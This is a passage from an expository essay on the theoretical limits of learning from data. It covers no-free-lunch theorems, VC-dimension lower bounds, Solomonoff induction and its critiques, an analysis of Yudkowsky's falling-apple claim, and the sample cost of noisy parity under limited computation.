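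Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result "extremely weak", since an expected error of 49.9 per cent would satisfy it. They also show that a learner that chooses the simplest function consistent with its data still needs suitable examples. Suppose the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings, in numerical order, and the label is the first digit. If the learner sees only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest hypothesis is then that the label is always 0, which is wrong for the other eight. Choosing the examples at random would usually prevent this.

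### Structure in real data

Whether one learner can handle many real problems depends on what those problems have in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for shared structure by compressing the labels of real datasets. Almost no random data can be compressed, and the chance of shortening a random string by 21 bits or more is at most about one in a million. So if a dataset's labels shrink by much more than that, they almost certainly did not come from a uniform distribution.

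They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in a dataset. If the receiver already has the inputs and there are ten equally common classes, sending the labels as a plain list takes about 3.3 bits per label. A network that gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent reduces this to about 0.15 bits. But the sender also has to transmit the network and the code for using it, so the total is smaller only if the network has learned a pattern that is simpler than the list.

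On most of the tables of data they tried, the total was much shorter than the plain list. They also compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small pictures. This rules out uniformly random labels, but compressible datasets could still have quite different structures.

Their next experiment is more relevant to specialised learners. Convolutional networks are designed for pictures, where neighbouring pixels are related and an object can appear anywhere. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from unrelated fields, including data for predicting flight delays and clicks on web links, and turned each row into a picture by making every column a pixel. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relation, but a small convolutional network still learned to predict the labels well.

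They also calculated a guarantee for the network's error on new data:

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R is the error on new data, R̂ is the error on the training data, K is the length in bits of the compressed network, n is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A network that compresses well gets a tighter guarantee. For the tables, the guaranteed error was close to the measured error, so the simplicity of the networks' solutions could explain most of their success.

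Goldblum and colleagues then looked for the same preference in language models. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produced it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences as their complexity rose, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions.

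GPT-3 could have picked up this preference for simple sequences from human writing. To test that, the researchers had an untrained copy of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, generate sequences of ten symbols. Simple, repetitive sequences were again exponentially more common. Training strengthened the preference but didn't create it, so it must come from the network's design and the way its parameters are initially set, both of which people chose.

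Goldblum and colleagues also argue that choosing between learners needs little human judgement. Suppose that a program tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 examples held back from training. They calculate that, with a probability above 99 per cent, the chosen model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back examples. (The formula they cite gives a smaller gap, about 2.4 points.) The gap is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, which is only about 18 for 100 million. The guarantee does not mean that any of the models is good. If all of them do badly on the held-back examples, the chosen one will probably do badly on new data too.

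Another experiment combined a small vision network that does well on small datasets with a large one that does well on large datasets, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better of the two networks on both small and large datasets. This is evidence against the common advice to choose a learner according to how much data is available.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that one learner can do well on many of the problems people work on. They are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people collect a dataset when they expect to find a pattern in it. A table of flight delays, for example, exists because someone thought delays were predictable.

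Ebtekar and colleagues raise a more basic objection by asking what complexity is measured relative to and why a preference for low complexity deserves trust. The meta-theorem applies to any answer that relies on past success. They measure simplicity relative to everything the learner already has access to, and prove an optimality result for a form of Solomonoff induction that uses this measure. In the example of the nineteen numbers, a short program can select f₁ after the first observation, but a program that selected f₂ before the third observation would need the equivalent of the observations built into it.

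### Learners that take their bias as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald question a different assumption of the theorems, that a learner is a fixed rule that takes in data and produces predictions. They call such a learner "data-only", and any bias it has must be part of the rule. But with many standard methods, the user supplies both the data and a *model*, which here means a class of hypotheses to consider. The model contains the bias, and the method itself is generic.

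A simple method of this kind chooses the hypothesis in the model that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Two observations are enough for it to find f₁ if the user gives it the straight lines from the example of the nineteen numbers, or f₂ if she gives it the contrived cubics. The method does not favor either model, but it is clearly better than one that chooses the hypothesis with the most mistakes. Learning theorists can prove guarantees of this sort relative to any model, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is the only justification a general method needs.

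They accept that every data-only learner must have a bias and that none is universal. But they reject the conclusion that all learners are equally good, because it depends on a uniform distribution that nobody has given a reason to believe in.

Their distinction helps in assessing Chollet's claim. A person might use evidence almost as well as possible given the hypotheses she considers, even if those hypotheses suit the task badly. The two children at the zoo, for example, used the evidence equally well and differed only in their priors. Evidence that people use their data well is therefore not evidence that they start with good priors, and someone with better priors could still learn much faster.

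### Wolpert's reading

Wolpert agrees that the real world is not uniform. He describes the uniform average as a tool for proving results about other distributions and says that the theorems do not advocate it. What matters to him is a formula for expected performance, which in simplified form is:

$$\text{performance of } A = \sum_f P(f) \times (\text{performance of } A \text{ on } f)$$

The probability that the world presents the function f, written P(f), does not depend on the learner, and how well the learner does on f does not depend on P(f). So a learner succeeds to the extent that it does well on the functions it is likely to meet. Wolpert extends the theorem from functions to distributions. If one algorithm does better than another under some choices of P(f), it must do correspondingly worse under the rest.

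Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, in which a scientist holds back part of her data, trains several learners on the rest and keeps the one that does best on the held-back part. If a second scientist always keeps the one that does worst, the theorem implies that she does as well as the first when their results are averaged over all target functions. Wolpert doesn't expect anyone to adopt the second method, but he argues that preferring the first requires an assumption about P(f) that nobody has managed to write down.

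Because wins and losses are weighted by size, one algorithm can be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest, according to a brief from the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre where Wolpert works. For example, it could win by 1 point on 90 problems and lose by 9 points on 10. Wolpert also notes that one algorithm can sometimes beat another by a margin that the other never achieves in return on any function, and he speculates that such asymmetries might eventually justify cross-validation.

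His answer to Lattimore and Hutter follows from the formula. They assumed a particular prior and found that some learners do better under it, as the theorems imply. He seems to be right, but this doesn't undermine their argument, because they wanted to show that an assumption much broader than knowledge of a single field is enough to make learning possible.

Wolpert has had a longer dispute with the philosopher Gerhard Schurz about David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Schurz defends *meta-induction*, a strategy that relies on whichever available methods have predicted best so far. Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, accepts that this offers a kind of free lunch. The theorems compare the average performance of separate algorithms, while meta-induction exploits the correlations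 between their errors.

Whether past observations help predict the next one depends on the prior. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times. A prior that is uniform over sequences gives each of the 1,024 sequences the same probability, so after nine heads the chance of a tenth is still one half. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, attributes this result to Carnap and describes Wolpert's theorem as a generalisation of it. A prior that is uniform over frequencies gives the same probability to each possible number of heads, from none to ten, so after nine heads the chance of a tenth is 10/11.

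Wolpert claims that Schurz advocates this second prior and that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict it. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior. If Schurz is right, his strategy escapes this objection, but it only keeps up with the best available method, so it will still predict badly if every available method is bad.

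### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not show which problems the world contains. That depends on P(f), which we can estimate only from evidence about the world, interpreted with some bias we already have. Towell is therefore right that a claim about optimal learning has to specify a range of problems. But he would need other evidence to show that people are well adapted to only a small part of the range that matters.

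The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that a learner that is good at one real task must be bad at another. A learner could be excellent at both recognising faces and learning grammar, because its worse performance could be confined to functions that nobody will ever encounter. For the same reason, the theorems do not rule out a mind that learns everything people care about from a tenth of the examples people need. There may be trade-offs between real tasks, for example because a brain has limited space, but the proofs do not involve such limits.

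## Is there a limit to how little data a learner needs?

There is a limit, but its size depends on what the learner knows before seeing any data. If the learner knows how often each hypothesis turns out to be true, we can calculate the limit exactly. If it knows only which hypotheses are possible, we can prove a minimum number of examples for the worst case. If it knows neither, the usual standard is Solomonoff induction, and people disagree about whether that sets a meaningful limit.

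### A known prior

A *Bayes-optimal learner* has the lowest expected error of any learner when its tasks come from a known prior. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule and gives the answer least likely to be wrong.

Suppose the first child at the zoo, after hearing one tapir named, has to guess whether a zebra is also a tapir. The answer is yes only if "tapir" means any four-legged animal, and she gives that meaning a 30 per cent chance. Answering "no" therefore has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, and answering "yes" has a 70 per cent chance. A child who answers "yes" might be right this time, but over many new words whose meanings follow the same percentages, a child who always answers "yes" will make more than twice as many mistakes as one who always answers "no". The same comparison works for any question and any data, so no learner can beat the Bayes-optimal one on average.

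The prior also determines how much data the learner needs. Suppose there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) hypotheses, all equally likely, and exactly one is true. The learner can ask any yes-or-no question. She does best by halving the remaining hypotheses each time, which leaves one after 20 answers. Nineteen answers aren't enough to identify every hypothesis, because they can come out in only 524,288 ways. Each answer carries at most one *bit* of information, and she needs 20 bits. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each carries only about 0.53 bits, and she needs about 38 answers to be nearly sure.

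Now suppose her prior gives one hypothesis half of the probability and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. She first asks whether that hypothesis is true. If it is, she is finished after one answer, because her prior already contained the other 19 bits. In general, a hypothesis that starts with probability P takes about log₂(1/P) bits to establish.

If the favourite is false, she still has over a million hypotheses to search and needs about 21 answers in total. Even if the favourite is true half the time, she needs about 11 answers on average. Someone who saw her finish after one answer would have to watch her on many tasks to tell whether her prior was good or just lucky.

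Asking about a favoured hypothesis first saves 19 questions when it is true and adds only one when it is false. The learner therefore loses little by having a favourite, even if all the hypotheses are in fact equally likely and the favourite is almost always false.

### A known class of hypotheses

Often nobody knows the prior, but the learner can assume that the true rule belongs to some class. The minimum amount of data then depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

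In each of the eight oatmeal rules, at most one feature decides whether a bowl is tasty. Three bowls, one only hot, one only bright and one only smelly, can be labelled in eight ways, and each rule gives a different labelling. For instance, "tasty if hot" labels only the first bowl tasty, and "tasty if not smelly" labels only the first two tasty. Four bowls can be labelled in sixteen ways, which eight rules cannot all produce, so the VC dimension of this class is 3. The class of all 256 functions has a VC dimension of 8.

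The standard lower bound applies to a learner that receives correctly labelled examples at random. Let d be the VC dimension, ε the highest error rate on new examples that we will accept, and δ the highest acceptable probability that the learner fails to reach it. If d is at least 2, ε is at most 1/8 and δ is at most 1/100, the number of examples m must satisfy:

$$m \ge \max\left\{ \frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \right\}$$

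The second term comes from rare cases. Suppose two rules disagree about only one kind of input, which makes up 1 per cent of the total. A learner that has never seen this kind of input has no evidence about which rule is true. The chance of never seeing it in m examples is 0.99 to the power m, which does not fall below 1 per cent until m reaches 459. The formula gives a slightly lower figure, 456. The first term comes from classes in which many rare cases can vary independently, so the learner must see a good share of them.

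An email filter might give each of 1,000 features a weight, add them up and call the message spam if the total is above a threshold. The class of such filters has a VC dimension of 1,001. If we want at most 1 per cent error with 99 per cent reliability, the first term is 1,000 ÷ 0.32 = 3,125, so the learner needs at least 3,125 labelled messages. If we accept 5 per cent error, the minimum falls to 625.

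These are worst-case figures. For every learner, the class contains at least one rule that the learner cannot learn from fewer examples under some distribution of messages, but it may learn other rules much faster. A person who learns to recognise spam from fifty messages does not contradict the theorem, because she started with a preference among the rules that suited the messages she received.

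The bound depends only on the size and flexibility of the class of rules, so it doesn't help us choose which preference to start with. Ebtekar and colleagues include a proof that if we pick any function and reverse every rule's answer wherever that function equals 1, the VC dimension stays the same. The eight oatmeal rules, scrambled this way, therefore need the same minimum number of examples as the sensible version.

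A learner that chooses its own examples sometimes needs far fewer of them. Suppose 1,023 objects stand in a row, and those to the left of an unknown boundary have one label while those to the right have the other. A learner can find the boundary in 10 tests by testing the middle object and repeatedly halving the remaining range. A passive learner, which receives random objects, needs about 1,500 draws on average to see the two objects next to the boundary. A limit for passive learners therefore doesn't apply to a scientist who designs her own experiments.

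### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction considers every program that could generate the data, so nobody has to supply a list of hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace it to Occam's razor and to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the observations. Solomonoff's method keeps them all but favours the shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it covers every inductive problem, since we can restate even classification as predicting the next item in a sequence.

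Each extra bit in a program halves its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, so a program's weight is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The predictor drops the programs whose output conflicts with the data and combines the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights.

Suppose a program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the shortest program that can do so is K bits long. Leike and Hutter (2015) recall in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a predictor that assigns a weight to each possible program, and always guesses the digit with more weight behind it, makes at most K mistakes. Each mistake rules out programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the shortest correct program has weight 2^(−K) and is never ruled out, so the total can halve at most K times. If K is 100, the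 predictor makes at most 100 mistakes in a billion digits.

But the bound is useless for short sequences. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long and the predictor sees only 500 digits, it could get every digit wrong without breaking the bound. The bound is therefore least informative for tasks that people learn from a handful of examples, where Chollet's claim is most attractive.

A second bound covers predictors that output probabilities. The usual penalty is *log loss*, the number of bits of surprise. It is one bit for an event that the predictor gave a probability of 1/2, and two bits for an event that it gave 1/4. Suppose we combine many predictors into one by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. The combination's total loss exceeds that of any member by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that member's weight, whatever the data and however long the predictors run. This difference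 is the combination's *regret* against that member.

The favourite hypothesis had a weight of 1/2, so the combination's regret, meaning its total loss beyond that hypothesis's own, is at most one bit. The limit is about 20 bits for a member with a weight of one in a million. Solomonoff induction is a combination of this kind that includes every computable predictor. Its regret against a predictor with a 1,000-bit program is at most 1,000 bits plus a constant, or about a thousandth of a bit per prediction over a million predictions.

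If a computable random process generates the data, the guarantee extends to every rival, including those that no computer could run. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, on average, no rival beats the ideal predictor by more than roughly the length of the shortest description of the process. They put little weight on this version because the world may have no short description.

### The information vantage point

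Ordinary Solomonoff induction starts without background knowledge, so specialized predictors can beat it by a wide margin. For example, a program that contains an English dictionary will predict English text much better at first. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the ideal predictor access to everything the learner already has. They call this starting point an *information vantage point*, which consists of a computer and all the stored information it can consult.

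How much information someone needs to reproduce the text of *Hamlet* depends on what she already has. With no relevant background, she needs the whole play written out. With decompression software, she needs only a compressed file, and with an internet connection, a short download command. If she has memorised the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, a method is accessible from a vantage point, meaning a given set of knowledge and tools, if a short program can find or build the method from there.

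Let q be the background information, x the data, and p the rival predictor's code. Their Theorem 3 then limits the ideal predictor's regret:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \;\le\; MI^q(p : x) + c$$

The two losses on the left are those of the ideal predictor, M^q, and the rival that runs the code p. The first term on the right is the *algorithmic mutual information* between p and the data x, which is how many fewer bits someone who already had q would need to describe x if they also had p. The constant c depends only on the computer used.

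Suppose the data are 100 fair coin tosses. The ideal predictor gives each result a probability of about one half and loses about 100 bits. A rival whose code contains the first 40 results loses only 60. Its 40-bit advantage equals the information about the tosses that its makers built in. Another rival's code contains a million random digits unrelated to the tosses, which give it no advantage. Earlier bounds used the length of the rival's code, so they would have allowed this second rival a lead of a million bits.

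Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that nobody can produce such inside information from nothing. Suppose a designer with the same background q follows a recipe that takes 50 bits to write down and may include random choices. On average, the code she produces contains no more than about 50 bits of information about the data. Her chance of exceeding that by 20 bits is at most about one in a million, up to a constant factor.

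The standard is extremely demanding, because the ideal predictor has already worked out every consequence of what it knows. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with unlimited computation, a researcher in 1960, and perhaps even Plato, could have found the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. But neither could have computed the observations of a modern telescope. By this standard, a physicist wastes data if she runs an experiment whose result already followed from evidence she had.

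The answer also depends on where we draw the line between background and data. Suppose a learner has seen a million zeros. The ideal predictor becomes almost certain that the next digit is 0 if the zeros are part of the sequence it is predicting, but if they are background to a new task, it has to leave a substantial probability for 1, because it is now compared with other predictors that are tested only on the new task. Treating each task as a new sequence gives a separate guarantee for each one, while treating a lifetime as one long sequence gives a better guarantee for the total.

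The theorem gives a precise meaning to the idea that a person is close to the limit. She is close if she predicts nearly as well as an ideal predictor with access to everything in her brain, including whatever evolution put there. But this limit depends on the information in her brain, and a mind with better information could still need much less data.

### An ideal that no computer can run

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it combines every program, including those that run forever without producing another digit, and no general method can identify them. No computable predictor can match it on all data, either. For each one, there is another predictor of about the same speed that confidently predicts the opposite, and a sequence on which that second predictor is always right. The first predictor's regret on that sequence can grow without limit.

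Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the ideal predictor is uncomputable and describe it as an optimum for unlimited computing power. The theorem still holds even if nobody can reach the limit, but uncomputability affects how critics of Chollet can use it. If a person needs 100 examples and the ideal predictor needs 10, the minimum for any physical mind could still be 90. How much limits on computing power raise the minimum is a separate question.

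The theorem also depends on log loss, which allows a predictor to hedge. If the ideal predictor had to commit to 0 or 1, an adversary who knew its method could always make the next digit the opposite, and it would get all of the first 1,000 digits wrong. A learner that always guesses 0 and another that always guesses 1 would make 1,000 mistakes between them on the same digits, so at least one would get 500 or more right, even though both are very short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that such a sequence would not arise naturally, because constructing it requires knowing what an uncomputable predictor will do. This seems reasonable, but it adds an assumption about the world, and the theorem was attractive mainly because it didn't need one.

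### Badly chosen machines

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, so measuring it requires choosing a reference machine. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the reference machine changes the ideal predictor's number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter point out that, in this sense, prediction works with any reference machine.

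"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a bad prior can harm AIXI, the version of Solomonoff induction that acts, much more than it harms Solomonoff induction itself. The paper constructs a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a large weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy but yields zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Unless the agent expects almost no reward from following the policy, it never departs from it, and so never discovers that the penalty isn't real.

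A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly. With a reward of 1 for each correct digit, AIXI then averages 1/3, while an agent that guesses by tossing a coin averages 1/2. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence is entirely subjective, because the choice of universal Turing machine can give AIXI a score close to the minimum or give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum.

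Allowing only machines that translate easily to and from some ordinary one doesn't exclude the bad machine when the dogma is a simple policy. If the agent is to follow the policy whenever its expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum, translating ordinary programs for the bad machine takes only about ten extra bits. Translating in the other direction requires a description of the policy, which is short for a policy as simple as doing nothing. Someone would also still have to choose the ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter describe one attempt to derive a natural choice mathematically by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

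Pure prediction has a milder form of the same problem. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable machine can give Solomonoff's prior any shape. For example, if a child will hear exactly fifty labelled examples, someone can choose a machine whose "ideal" predictor expects whichever fifty labels they like.

To avoid an arbitrary choice of language, they include the learner's languages and tools in her background information. If she has access to a more suitable machine, that information already contains a translator for it, and the ideal predictor needs only a short pointer to find it. Specifying one of three available machines takes about two bits. The choice of language then depends on what the learner has access to, which is a factual question.

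The constant c remains, and it depends on the underlying machine. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people can agree on a machine that keeps the constants small, but no theorem singles one out. An uncertainty of twenty bits would be negligible over a million predictions, but a child who learns a word from three examples receives only a few bits of evidence in total, so the same uncertainty would leave the limit undefined for practical purposes.

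Their answer is therefore convincing for long sequences and shared background knowledge, but weak for learning from a few examples. It does not extend to AIXI, because Theorem 3 is about prediction and an agent's actions affect which data it sees. Leike and Hutter mention a modified agent that explores more and eventually does well on average in every computable environment. But this result doesn't limit how much data the agent needs, and the exploration includes actions that the agent expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

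### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks people use far more data than an ideal reasoner would need. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", scientists study a signal of about 4.2 million bits from outside their universe. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later post, summarises the story's argument that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists but was still very inefficient in an absolute sense. According to the summary, a large team that studied a transmission bit by bit could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture.

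Yudkowsky went further in a passage that titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, examined in 2023. He imagined a superintelligence that reasons by Bayes' rule and watches a webcam. He wrote that by the third frame of a falling apple, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and would have it "under direct consideration", though he did not claim that it would prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's.

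One argument that a learner could need very little data starts from the amount of data in an image. An uncompressed image of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, while the basic equations of physics might fit into a few thousand. If each bit of the image could rule out half of the remaining theories, a single image would be more than enough to identify the right one.

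But most of those bits have no bearing on gravity, because they record the colour of the apple, the arrangement of the grass and the noise in the camera. Three frames of the same scene also share most of their content. And to predict any pixels from a theory of physics, the learner has to add assumptions about the camera, the light and the position of the apple. Those assumptions could take far longer to describe than the laws themselves.

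The apple's motion provides even less evidence. At 30 frames per second, an apple that starts from rest has fallen about 5 millimetres by the second frame and 22 millimetres by the third, a ratio of about 1 to 4, which fits Galileo's law. But if the learner doesn't know the apple's starting speed, any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so it needs a fourth frame to test the law.

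Distinguishing theories of gravity is much harder. Newton's law implies that gravity gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of about one metre, the apple drops about 0.05 micrometres further than it would in the same time under a constant pull. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is about one twenty-thousandth of a pixel. General relativity's correction to Newton's law is even smaller.

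A constant pull, Newton's law and Einstein's theory therefore give these frames practically the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratios between the theories' probabilities almost unchanged. Suppose a constant pull takes 100 bits to describe and general relativity takes 500. Einstein's theory then starts out 2^(−400) times as probable as a constant pull, and the ratio is still about 2^(−400) after the third frame. Titotal illustrated this underdetermination with computer-generated pictures of an apple and of grass, which could be made without either Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity.

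Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that general relativity may not be much more complicated than Newton's law. Its equations are short once you know the geometry of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might have worked that geometry out long before it saw an apple. This is a fair point, but it only raises the theory's prior probability. The frames would still not help the superintelligence choose between the two theories.

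Yudkowsky's claim about general relativity is trivially true in its weakest form, because Solomonoff induction assigns some probability to every computable theory before the first frame arrives. In any stronger form, the claim seems to be wrong. His claim about Galileo's law is much more plausible. A few clear frames and a preference for simple laws would be enough to make that law a leading hypothesis, yet people had watched things fall for thousands of years before anyone stated it. Some important discoveries may therefore require far less data than people actually used to make them.

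Underdetermination can also explain failures that look like poor learning. Ebtekar and colleagues discuss an image classifier that learns to tell water birds from land birds by looking for water in the background. If the ideal predictor would make the same mistake given the same pictures and background knowledge, no better algorithm can fix it, and the classifier's designers have to supply more information. If the ideal predictor would avoid the mistake, there is room for a better algorithm.

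Evidence for general relativity came from observations where its predictions differ from those of Newton's law of gravity, such as the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers reported in 1859 that Newton's law could not fully account for this rotation, and Einstein explained it in 1915. An ideal reasoner might have needed less than those 56 years of further data. But the leading explanation in 1859 was an unseen planet, which was plausible because the same reasoning had led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Even an ideal reasoner would have had to treat that explanation as possible until searches near the Sun failed to find the planet.

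## How does limited computing power change the limit?

Limited computing power can multiply the number of samples a learner needs by billions. A set of examples may contain enough information to determine the answer even though no known method can find it in a reasonable time. Learning a hidden parity is the standard example.

### A lamp with 120 switches

Suppose a panel has 120 switches and one lamp. Some of the switches matter and the rest do nothing. The lamp shows the *parity* of the number of switches that matter and are up, so it is on when that number is odd and off when it is even. The learner sees random settings of the panel, each with the state of the lamp, and has to work out which switches matter. There are 2¹²⁰ possible answers and each example gives at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 120 examples to be sure of telling them apart.

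Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, describe the usual method, which relies on adding examples together. To add two settings, count a switch as up if it is up in exactly one of them. The lamp follows the same rule. Here are three examples from a panel with only three switches, where 1 means up:

- 110: lamp on
- 011: lamp on
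- 010: lamp off

The last example shows that switch 2 doesn't matter. Adding that example to 110 gives 100 with the lamp on, so switch 1 matters. Adding it to 011 gives 001 with the lamp on, so switch 3 matters too.

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, does this systematically. For n switches it needs n independent examples, meaning none is a sum of others. With 120 switches, 130 random examples contain enough independent ones more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and the calculation takes about 1.7 million (120³) simple steps. A phone could do it instantly, so limited computing power makes almost no difference here.

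Now suppose one lamp reading in ten is wrong at random. Each example then carries about 0.53 bits, so the minimum rises to about 226 examples. With 300 examples, the true set of switches disagrees with about 30 of the readings, while a typical wrong set disagrees with about 150. The chance that any wrong set fits as well as the true one is below 1 per cent. The number of examples needed to identify the true set is still roughly proportional to the number of switches.

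But finding the set that fits best is extremely hard. A computer that tested a billion billion sets per second would need about 42 billion years to try them all, three times the age of the universe.

Gaussian elimination no longer works, because adding examples also adds their errors. Blum and colleagues show that if a fraction η of the readings are wrong, the sum of s readings is right with probability

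$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^s$$

If each reading is right 90 per cent of the time, a sum of eight is right 58 per cent of the time. Elimination on 120 switches typically adds together about 60 examples, so the result is right 50.00008 per cent of the time.

### More examples in place of more time

Blum and colleagues found a faster method that uses many more examples than the answer requires, so that it can find useful sums of only a few examples each. For 120 switches, it could work as follows:

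1. Divide the switches into four blocks of 30 and collect about 4.3 billion examples.
2. Group the examples that have the same setting in the last block, and add one member of each group to all the others. The last block cancels out, so all its switches are now down.
3. Do the same for the third block and then the second. Each remaining setting is now a sum of eight original examples, and only its first 30 switches can be up.
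4. Look for a setting in which only switch 1 is up. One turns up in about 63 per cent of runs, and its lamp reading indicates whether switch 1 matters.

That reading is right only 58 per cent of the time, so the learner must repeat the process with new examples and take a majority vote. About 800 runs are enough to identify all the switches with roughly 99 per cent reliability, because she can reuse each run's examples for the other switches by reordering the columns. Those runs use more than three trillion examples in total, about ten billion times as many as the 300 that are enough in principle.

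For n switches, trying every set takes a number of examples proportional to n but about 2ⁿ steps. Blum and colleagues' method takes

$$2^{O(n/\log n)}$$

examples and a similar number of steps, where O allows for a constant factor. This is still a huge number for large n. Nobody has proved that a fast method with few examples is impossible, although some cryptography depends on there being none.

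The difficulty disappears if the learner can set the switches herself. She can put up one switch at a time, read the lamp 13 times and take the majority. This takes 1,560 readings for the whole panel.

| Situation with 120 switches | Examples | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|
| No errors, elimination | 130 | 2 million |
| 10 per cent errors, trying every set | 300 | 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 10 per cent errors, adding in blocks | 3 trillion | 10¹⁵ |
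| 10 per cent errors, learner sets the switches | 1,560 | 2,000 |

### Memory and sample efficiency

Too little memory can also increase the number of examples a learner needs, even when every reading is correct. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner needs exponentially many random examples to learn a parity if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches. Elimination avoids this by storing about 120 examples of 120 bits each. A learner that stores only its current guess would have to test it against new examples, discard it when it fails and try another. On average, it would try about half of the 2¹²⁰ possible sets before finding the right one.

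Raz's theorem is a problem for Chollet's view. He counts working memory as an advantage machines have that is separate from the ratio of experience to skill, but in the theorem more memory directly improves that ratio. Chollet could reply that people get the extra memory from pen and paper, but then he would have to include them when he measures how close people are to the limit.

Parity is an artificial problem, but similar gaps occur in ordinary statistics. One example is checking whether a few variables among many, such as a handful of genes among thousands, vary together. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 proof by Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet that any reasonably fast method for this needs more data than the theoretical minimum. The proof assumes that another problem is hard to solve quickly, as most specialists believe it is.

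### Information for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program that assigns probabilities to the possible datasets and runs within a time limit T. A program's total cost is its own length plus the number of bits of surprise the data still hold for it. The best program is

$$P^* = \operatorname*{arg\,min}_{P \text{ runs in time } T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

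where X is the dataset and |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, which measures the structure that the learner can find. The remaining surprise is the data's *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random.

For example, suppose that three programs run within the time limit:

| Program length | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|
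| 1,000 bits | 50,000 bits | 51,000 bits |
| 6,000 bits | 40,000 bits | 46,000 bits |
| 20,000 bits | 35,000 bits | 55,000 bits |

The 6,000-bit program has the lowest total, so the epiplexity is 6,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 40,000 bits. A longer time limit might allow a shorter and more accurate program, which would lower both figures even though the data had not changed.

Their central theorem concerns pseudorandom generators, which are programs that expand a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. For a fast learner, the time-bounded entropy of an n-bit output is almost n bits and the epiplexity is close to a small constant. The learner therefore finds almost no structure, even though a short program and a short seed produced the whole string.

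Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. A learner that knew the generator and could test every seed would make at most 256 mistakes, by the same halving argument as for Solomonoff induction. Any fast learner would get about 500,000 bits wrong, however much of the string it had seen. The result for fast learners depends on the existence of secure generators, which is widely believed but unproven.

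Finzi and colleagues also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that are updated repeatedly by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. The models were given a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. They learned rule 15 quickly, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training continued. All three rules are equally short, at eight bits each.

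A learner with limited computing power can still identify rule 30 if it has few hypotheses to test. There are only 256 such rules, so a programmer who knew the data came from one of them could try them all on a laptop, and a single example would usually identify the right one. The models failed because they had neither that short list nor an easy way to carry out 48 steps in succession. In a related experiment on rule 54, a model that worked through the intermediate rows overtook one that predicted the final row directly, but only once it had enough computing power. Experiments like these measure what one kind of learner can extract in a given time, which may be much less than the best possible learner could extract.

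### Spending computing power to save text

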